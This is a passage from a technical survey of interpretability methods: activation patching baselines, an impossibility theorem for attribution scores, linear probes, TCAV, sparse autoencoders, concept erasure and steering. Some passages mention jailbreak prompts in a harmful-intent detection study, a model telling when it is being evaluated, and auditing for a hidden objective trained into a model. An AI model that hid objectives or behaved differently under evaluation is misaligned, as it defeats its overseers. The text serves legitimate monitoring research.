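Changing only the repeated name isolates the part of the computation that identifies who is giving the drink. A language model's activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The two prompts are identical up to the comma, so every activation in the first clause is identical too. Components that store "Mary" and "John" in that clause therefore score exactly 0, although the model could not give the answer without them.

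Replacing all the names in the prompt isolates the heads that carry the names themselves. A head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence copies "Alice" on the new prompt, so patching in its new output lowers the logit of "Mary". A head that records only that the second name is repeated has about the same output on both prompts, so it scores about 0.

Neither counterfactual can detect a component that responds only to whether some name occurs twice. Detecting it would require a prompt without any repetition, such as one in which Sarah gives the drink. Real heads may carry several kinds of information at once, and each counterfactual would then reveal a different part of what they do.

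The counterfactual also changes the scale of faithfulness. In the earlier example, m was 4 in the full model, 2 in the circuit and −4 in the fully patched model, so the circuit's faithfulness was 0.75. The value of −4 is plausible when only the repeated name changes. If all the names were replaced, the patched model would have no information favoring "Mary" or "John", so m would be near 0. The same circuit output would then give a faithfulness of about 2 / 4 = 0.5.

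### How much circuit results depend on the baseline

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word replacement on several tasks. In one experiment, they ran GPT-2 small on 500 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. They either added noise to the repeated name or replaced it with the other name, as in the first counterfactual above. They then restored one attention head at a time to its original output and measured how far the right answer recovered. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

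Zhang and Nanda used as a reference the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already described for this task. When they measured recovery by the probability of the right name, each method detected six of the 13 heads in that circuit's main groups, but not the same six. Noise detected one of the two heads that register a repeated word, while replacement detected neither. But replacement detected one of the three heads that copy the answer, all of which noise missed.

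Noise also made a first-layer head that helps with the task appear to hurt performance. This head looks back from the repeated name to its first occurrence, and Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely destroyed that attention. With replacement, the heads that copy the answer kept their normal attention pattern, with the roles of the two names swapped. They tentatively conclude that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce. A grey square may have a similar effect on an image classifier.

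In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier research had used noise and found that restoring the MLP blocks in the early-middle layers had the largest effect. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak when they replaced the landmark with another one. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. They do not call the noise result an illusion, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. They recommend using replacement, because it keeps the model on ordinary prompts, and measuring the logit difference.

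The same sensitivity affects tests of whole circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined three published circuits, including the one for Mary and John, making small, reasonable-looking changes to how researchers switch off the rest of the model. These changes often altered the faithfulness scores significantly. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows what replaced the components outside the circuit.

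Some conclusions hold when the baseline changes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. They chose components using counterfactual prompts and tested the circuits by setting those components to zero. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, switching off another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as switching off the task's own. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Comparing two circuits under one baseline is probably safer than relying on a single faithfulness score, because some of the disturbance affects both circuits.

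Li and Subramani also found a large disagreement between two methods that the baseline cannot explain. EAP-IG and RelP both used counterfactual activations as the baseline, yet for the same task, only 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit appeared in both. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

### The impossibility theorem

A careful choice of baseline doesn't settle what an attribution score can prove about a network. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit for a large family of saliency methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. "Feature" in their title means a part of the input.

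The theorem applies to scores that are both complete and linear. Scores are complete if they add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline. They are linear if, in a model that adds together a separate function of each input part, each part gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Together, the two conditions tightly constrain the score. In an additive model, a part's score must equal its function's value at the actual input minus that function's value at the baseline. The score contains no information about how the function behaves anywhere else.

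Take two models with a single input x, which has the actual value 1 and the baseline 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88, so the score doesn't show whether a slight increase in x would raise the output.

"No better than random guessing" refers here to the probability of answering correctly for f plus the probability for g. Suppose someone sees only the score and has to say whether a slight increase would raise the output. The score is the same for f and g, so if she says yes with probability p, she is right with probability p when the model is f and 1 − p when it is g. The two add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a biased coin without looking at the model. For the methods and model classes that the theorem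 covers, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs can vary continuously and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models like f and g, which agree at the input and the baseline but behave differently close to the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and dividing the score by x − x′ gives that slope.

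This worst-case result proves that the scores can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often real networks behave like g near the inputs people care about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then testing it directly, running the model repeatedly if necessary. In the example, one extra run with x at 1.1 answers the question.

### Whether the theorem reaches internal components

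The proof applies whether a function's inputs are pixels or activations. One can treat the activations of one layer as the inputs to the rest of the network. Arora and colleagues instead use as inputs the weights that blend each component's own activation with its counterfactual one. Integrated gradients over those weights is complete and linear, so the theorem covers it.

Many other scores for components are not complete. In the earlier examples, activation patching gave both redundant components a score of 0, and attribution patching gave the saturated component a score of 0. The theorem as stated does not cover these methods, but they can have the same problem. If x is a component's activation, patching it to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both f and g, so activation patching cannot distinguish them either.

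Attribution patching can distinguish f from g because it uses the gradient at the activation's actual value. It gives a score of 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly describes the effect of slightly increasing the activation. For g, however, the score wrongly implies that replacing the activation with 0 would raise the output, when it would lower it.

How much the theorem matters for circuit analysis therefore depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that giving a head its value from the counterfactual prompt lowers the logit difference by 2, an exact patch measures that directly, and the theorem does not cast doubt on it. She would need further experiments to claim that strengthening the head by 10% would make the model favour "Mary" more. Researchers who want to adjust a model's behaviour by turning components up or down are making claims like this one.

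### The reply from Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning a ranking of components. They first argue formally that the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score leaves the method's behaviour unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning and the method cannot be complete. When there is only one component, its blending weight must equal the chosen circuit size whatever its score is, so the score stays at its starting value of 0. If the method were linear, every score in an additive model would therefore have to be 0.

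This argument is weak by itself. Subtracting the average from a set of integrated-gradients scores also makes them incomplete, but anyone with the scores could do that, so it adds no information about the model and the theorem's limit still holds. Under one way of sampling the circuit sizes, Matryoshka Attribution in effect starts from such centred scores, so it can only overcome the limit through its later training steps.

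Arora and colleagues put more weight on a second argument. Bilodeau and colleagues had called for methods that directly optimise the task of interest, and Matryoshka Attribution lets the user state that task as a loss function. This is a good reply, but in making it Arora and colleagues concede the theorem's main practical lesson, which is that one set of scores cannot answer every question about a model. If a researcher trains the ranking to preserve the difference between "Mary" and "John" against one kind of counterfactual, the ranking is evidence about that difference under that kind of counterfactual. She may need to train a new ranking for a different question.

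The reply also gives up an attractive property of complete scores, which is that they measure each component's share of the effect. Integrated gradients divides a total effect among the components, so a component that scores 2 out of 8 accounts for a quarter of it. The scores in Matryoshka Attribution only rank the components, so a component with twice the score of another need not contribute twice as much.

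A method that escapes the theorem can still produce a wrong ranking, because completeness and linearity are enough to allow the failure but are not required for it. The evidence for Matryoshka Attribution therefore has to come from experiments such as the benchmark results. The method's training objective and the benchmark's main metric use the same logit difference and the same kind of counterfactual prompt. A high score is good evidence that the method optimises its objective, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under another baseline.

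## Concept directions, from labelled probes to features found without labels

Attention heads and neurons are convenient to score because the architecture already separates them, but they often don't match single concepts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions. Researchers therefore also look for concepts as directions in activation space. They can fit a direction to labelled examples of a concept, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find thousands of directions without labels.

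### Linear probes and differences in means

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation vector h and turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function keeps p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high on examples labelled with the concept and low on the others. The vector w is the probe's concept direction. Moving h along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w does not change p.

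A simpler method takes the average activation of the examples with the concept and subtracts the average activation of the examples without it. This difference in means is also a concept direction, but it can differ from the probe's. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is unrelated noise that shifts both coordinates equally. A probe can recover c exactly by subtracting the second coordinate, which contains only noise, from the first, so it learns the direction (1, −1). In the difference in means the noise averages out, which leaves (1, 0), the change that the concept makes to the activation.

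The best direction for detecting a concept in a model's activations is not necessarily a good direction for adding the concept to them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace this point to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned the probe into a test of what affects an image classifier's output. They criticized saliency maps for two reasons. Each map covers a single picture, so someone who sees the ears highlighted brightly on one cat and dimly on another cannot tell how much ears matter for cats in general. Users also cannot choose which concepts a map shows.

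The concept activation vector v comes from a linear classifier that separates one layer's activations for images of the concept from those for random images. The vector has length 1 and points towards the concept's side of the boundary. In some experiments, about 30 pictures of the concept from a search engine were enough to train the classifier.

For an image x and a class such as "zebra", the sensitivity to the concept is

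S(x) = g(x) · v

where g(x) is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the layer's activations. S(x) is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score (TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's inputs for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of the class's inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of the class's inputs)

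If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, stripes score 0.9 for the class "zebra". The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found that the concept of a Siberian husky matters for dogsleds.

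### Features learned without labels

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding row of W_dec is that feature's direction. So x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. One common version, JumpReLU, keeps only the entries above a learned threshold. Another, TopK, keeps the K largest. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

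A standard loss function for training is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by λ. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of nonzero entries instead, and TopK SAEs need no penalty because K already limits that number. The idea also applies outside language, as early SAEs learned features such as edges from images.

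The features have no names after training. A common way to label one is to show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). The website Neuronpedia publishes labels of this kind for Gemma Scope.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The comparison fits the encoder, which reads each feature with its own weighted sum. The decoder then has a separate direction for writing the feature back, whereas TCAV uses one vector for both purposes. The training also differs:

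| | Probe or concept activation vector | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the concept? | The researcher, through labelled examples | Nobody in advance; a person or a language model names the feature later |
| What does training optimise? | Separation of the labelled examples | Accurate reconstruction with few active features |
| Must the direction help to reconstruct the activation? | No | Yes |

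The difference in the last row affects which concepts each method finds. A probe can find a concept that accounts for a tiny part of the activation, as long as the concept's direction separates the labelled examples. Using a feature for such a concept does little to improve an SAE's training objective, especially if the concept is rare. But an SAE can learn features that nobody specified in advance. Neither kind of training tests whether the model uses the direction.

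### One inner product, two scores

Suppose that the gradient of a logit with respect to a two-dimensional activation is (0.5, −0.2), and that a concept activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is

0.5 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14

Now suppose that an SAE has a feature with the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), and that its activation on this input is 3. Raising the feature's activation by a small amount moves the reconstructed vector by that amount along (0.6, 0.8). By the chain rule, the gradient of the logit with respect to the feature's activation is therefore also 0.14. Attribution patching with a baseline of zero multiplies this gradient by the activation:

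3 × 0.14 = 0.42

TCAV's sensitivity and the attribution score of an SAE feature are thus the same inner product, except that the attribution score is multiplied by the feature's activation, 3. With a counterfactual prompt on which the feature has activation 1, the factor would be 3 − 1 = 2 and the score 0.28.

Multiplying by the activation makes the attribution score 0 when the feature is inactive, though the sensitivity can still be 0.14. The score therefore estimates how much the concept contributed to the logit on this input, whereas TCAV estimates whether more of the concept would raise the logit, even in a picture that contains none of it.

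Both use the gradient at a single point, so saturation can reduce both to 0 for a concept that matters. TCAV has an additional problem when the classifier's direction partly reflects noise. In the earlier example, the direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) as a unit vector. If the logit's gradient is (0, −1), the sensitivity is 0.71, even though adding the concept itself, (1, 0), would not change the logit.

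### Sparse autoencoder features as classifiers

If SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, a few of them should make good classifiers, particularly when training data are scarce or misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and replicated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

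For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the model's activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

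Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on a task, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They compared this practitioner's performance with and without SAE probes among the options, because testing many SAEs and reporting only the best would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options would slightly lower average performance on new data.

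SAE probes still brought no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or mislabelled up to half of the training examples. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

An earlier report from Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly ahead on one dataset. It used each feature's highest activation across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Much of this apparent advantage came from weak baselines, which still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

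In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task with a more obvious use, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something like a word count. The training set had 4,046 examples. A further test set of 3,850 used other sources, jailbreaks and disguises, so a classifier that had memorised the training tricks would fail on it.

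Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both the training data and the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the reverse for good SAEs. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team trained a third kind of probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, x̂, instead of a few features. This probe also did significantly worse than an ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, so the restriction to a few features cannot explain the whole gap. Some of the information about harmful intent was in the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

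Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing negative results from their own work and from other groups. They expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring unsafe behaviour in frontier models with little computation. At the end of 2025 the team's leader described a wider change of course in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), which argued for choosing methods by their results on measurable tasks instead of aiming to reverse engineer whole models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being evaluated, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

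Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that experiments like DeepMind's test whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might give sparse probes that generalise no better than ordinary ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that such a large one meant the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE was poor.

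Another participant in the discussion with Marks pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the dataset. A feature for the model's concept would then match the human labels less well than a probe fitted to them, but might predict the model's behaviour better. This is a fair objection to using human labels as the standard, but it does not explain the information missing from the reconstruction. It also helps little if the goal is to catch harmful prompts, because the human definition of harm is the one that matters there.

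### Detecting and steering concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two uses of a concept direction, detection and steering. Detection means recognising texts that contain the concept. Steering means changing the model's activations so that its answers include the concept, usually by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream.

The benchmark drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, which should have favored the SAEs. For each concept, the supervised methods had 144 training examples, written mostly by language models. The detection tests included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction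 and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both uses) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
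| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The linear probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. This may be because part of the probe's direction serves to cancel noise, as in the two-coordinate example, but the benchmark does not test that explanation.

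The two rows for SAEs suggest that much of the poor detection came from the published labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored those labels and used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a feature that detected the concept adequately, but the concept's label was on a different feature. Steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well. Counting words alone scored 0.914 on detection, which suggests the task is easy, so the detection scores need some caution.

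The detection test also included two saliency methods, which scored each token in a trained classifier's input. Integrated gradients had an AUC of 0.426 and gradient times input had an AUC of 0.246, both below chance. Dividing one output among the input tokens is evidently a poor way to measure how strongly a passage expresses a concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen revisited the steering results in May 2026, using a different way to choose features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags, along with features that had little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. To steer the model, they fixed the feature's activation at a high value on every token.

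With features chosen in this way, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, on several forums, but prompting still did better. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead tried 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the results largely matched the poor ones in AxBench. The choice and labelling of features therefore seem to matter more than other differences between the two set-ups. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. However, Wu and colleagues write that they selected the strength in AxBench independently for every concept, so the way it was chosen probably does not explain the improvement.

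Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that their rebuttal is only partial. AxBench chose the concepts first and tested each method on them, whereas the new procedure kept the 50 pairs that suited the SAE best. Prompting also improved with the new tags, possibly because they were simpler than Neuronpedia's labels. The experiment shows that some SAE features work well for steering and that labelled data can be used to find them. It does not show that a suitable feature exists for every concept someone might need to steer.

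### Finding concepts nobody thought to label

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept at the start, and a supervised method can use that knowledge directly. They argue that an SAE should be more useful for finding "unknown" concepts, meaning those the researcher could not have specified beforehand, even if they are familiar once she sees them.

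Their best-documented example is a method for generating hypotheses about text, developed by a group that includes several of the same researchers. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selects the features that best predict how many readers engage with a headline, and has a language model describe them. These descriptions serve as hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. This comparison is good evidence that SAEs can aid discovery, but the SAE here discovered a pattern in headlines and their readers, not a step in a language model's computation.

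A second example concerns a model's internal steps. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, using a method closely related to the SAE, studied a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". Experiments that altered the features supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that position, but only after thinking to look for that word, whereas the unsupervised method found the feature without anyone specifying it in advance.

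In other cases, simpler tools have matched SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for punctuation could separate human texts from ChatGPT texts in one of their datasets. This was due to a flaw in the data, in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature and a plain probe both pointed to mislabelled sentences. Marks describes an exercise in which investigators looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs.

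These comparisons slightly favour the simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues found both flaws with SAE features before checking whether a probe would have revealed them, so they already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, and think they could plausibly have found them without SAEs, given more time. The convenience of SAEs helps in exploratory work, but it is a smaller advantage than access to concepts that no other method can reach.

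Marks expects discovery to account for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He puts more weight on cases where the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolate it. In an experiment he worked on, a classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. The researchers removed the features that looked related to gender without using any examples labelled by gender, which a probe for gender would have needed. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks concedes that this made the task less impressive. Deleting words would not help, however, with a concept that has no obvious vocabulary.

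Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis about headlines, a person or a language model can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without using the feature again. This protects against a feature that fires on only half of the relevant headlines, but not against missing a concept for which the SAE learned no feature.

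### Badly chosen concepts, with and without labels

A concept dataset can contain more than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues trained one concept activation vector on pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a vector for "model women", the closest matches all showed women wearing neckties. The vectors had picked up clothing and gender along with whatever else the pictures had in common. The test with 500 training runs would not reveal this, because only the random images change between runs. Sorting other pictures is a better check. Kim and colleagues also suggest training the classifier on two related concepts, such as brown and black hair, so that whatever the two sets share cancels out.

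An SAE is trained without a concept dataset, but its features can match a concept as poorly as a badly chosen dataset would. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for poodles, terriers and hounds. A researcher who treats the poodle feature as the model's concept of a dog makes the same mistake as one who builds a concept activation vector for dogs using only pictures of poodles.

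Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues analysed in 2024, is harder to notice. The general feature survives but stays silent on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature has taken over its role there. The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose a text about dogs has the activation (1, 0) and a text about poodles has (1, 1), which is the dog direction plus something specific to poodles. Consider two dictionaries of two features, with every direction of length 1:

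| Dictionary | Directions | Feature activations on "poodle" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both texts exactly, apart from rounding, and have the same penalty on the general dog text. The absorbed dictionary has a lower penalty on the other text, so training pushes toward it. Its first feature fires on dogs in general and would probably be labelled "dogs", but it doesn't fire on poodles.

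Absorption also distorts attribution scores. If the logit's gradient is (2, 0), only the general dog direction affects the output. But in the absorbed dictionary, the dog feature scores 0 on the poodle text, and the poodle feature scores 1.41 × 2 × 0.71, or about 2. A researcher would conclude from these scores that the model had relied on the breed, when any dog would have had the same effect.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with a similarly narrow boundary. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The general concept seems to be split by language, but the feature's published description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention the limit to English. A researcher who had trained a probe only on English sentences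 would at least have known about that limit in the training data.

A bad concept dataset is also easier to fix than a bad SAE feature. Someone can add the missing poodles or French sentences and retrain a small classifier in moments. The boundaries of SAE features depend on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the training text, so changing them usually means training a new SAE. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose also found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

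Some newer designs aim to reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which share only their name with Matryoshka Attribution, train nested dictionaries of different sizes together. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, which discourages the SAE from giving up its general features. Smith and colleagues think the design substantially reduces absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues included it when they compared eight SAE designs as probes. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the same experiments, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

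## Whether the model uses the information that a probe finds

Even if a researcher has chosen a concept well, labelled the examples correctly and trained a probe that makes no mistakes, the model may not use the information that the probe finds. The argument for this is older than circuit analysis. A probe can predict a concept from the activations at some layer as long as they are correlated with the concept, but later layers need not use everything that is correlated with it.

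A network with three hidden units, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) introduced for a related purpose in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes the gap easy to see. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Suppose a network has hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃, and its output y always equals x, which is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe that reads only h₁ is right every time, but h₁ has an output weight of 0, so it does not affect the output. The network does use the concept, through h₃, but the probe's accuracy on h₁ is not evidence of that. The unit h₂ is always 0, so a probe can learn nothing from it, yet changing it would strongly affect the output.

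The TCAV score partly answers the objection, because it combines the concept direction with the gradient. The gradient of y is (0, 2, 1), so the sensitivity along h₁ is 0. Researchers have also tried changing the activations directly, because a gradient is only a local estimate.

### Erasing the concept

If a model uses a concept, removing the concept from its activations should make it worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this as a test in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed concepts with iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues. INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, sets the activations to zero along the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

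The small network shows why INLP has to repeat the step. If the first classifier uses h₁, setting h₁ to zero leaves the output unchanged because h₃ holds a copy of the same information. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the concept. The second classifier uses h₃, and once h₃ is also set to zero, the output is always 0.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They edited the vectors that enter its final word-prediction step. Because any large edit can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Without any edit, BERT got about 94% of the words right. The other figures, also in percent except for the number of directions, were:

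| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
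| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe correctly identified whether a word starts a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure, although six is a very small sample.

The results for parts of speech are good evidence that the model uses this information, because erasing it did far more damage than the random control. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because the erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many destroys most of the information in the vectors, whichever directions are chosen. In a second control, the researchers gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations,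 so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy with nothing erased fell to about 58%, and erasing information about where phrases start and end now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. The effect is small, but it means the conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries holds at most for words it can already see.

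Erasure can mislead in other ways. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a later non-linear layer might still use the concept. It also removes any other information encoded in the same directions. And erasing a concept at one layer tests only whether later layers use it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and leave behind a trace that no longer matters.

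More recent experiments have also found that probes can read concepts from a model that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, a measure of distance, and which bracket was due to close next. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but performance collapsed when the model's attention to the bracket due to close was blocked. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the objects' tokens, even though those tokens no longer affect the answer. The tokens do affect the answer in the middle layers, where probes read the count poorly, so a low probe score is not good evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

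### Steering along the direction

Steering shows whether a concept direction can change the output, but not whether the model normally uses that direction. In the small network, adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2, twice the effect of adding 1 to h₃, even though h₂ carries no information on any real input.

Even if a probe can read a concept from a direction and steering along that direction changes the output, the direction may not carry the concept to the output. For example, the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, passes both tests. The activation along it is 0.71 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and moving one unit along it raises the output by 1.41. But the probe reads the concept only from h₁, while steering changes the output only through h₂, so neither unit carries the concept to the output.

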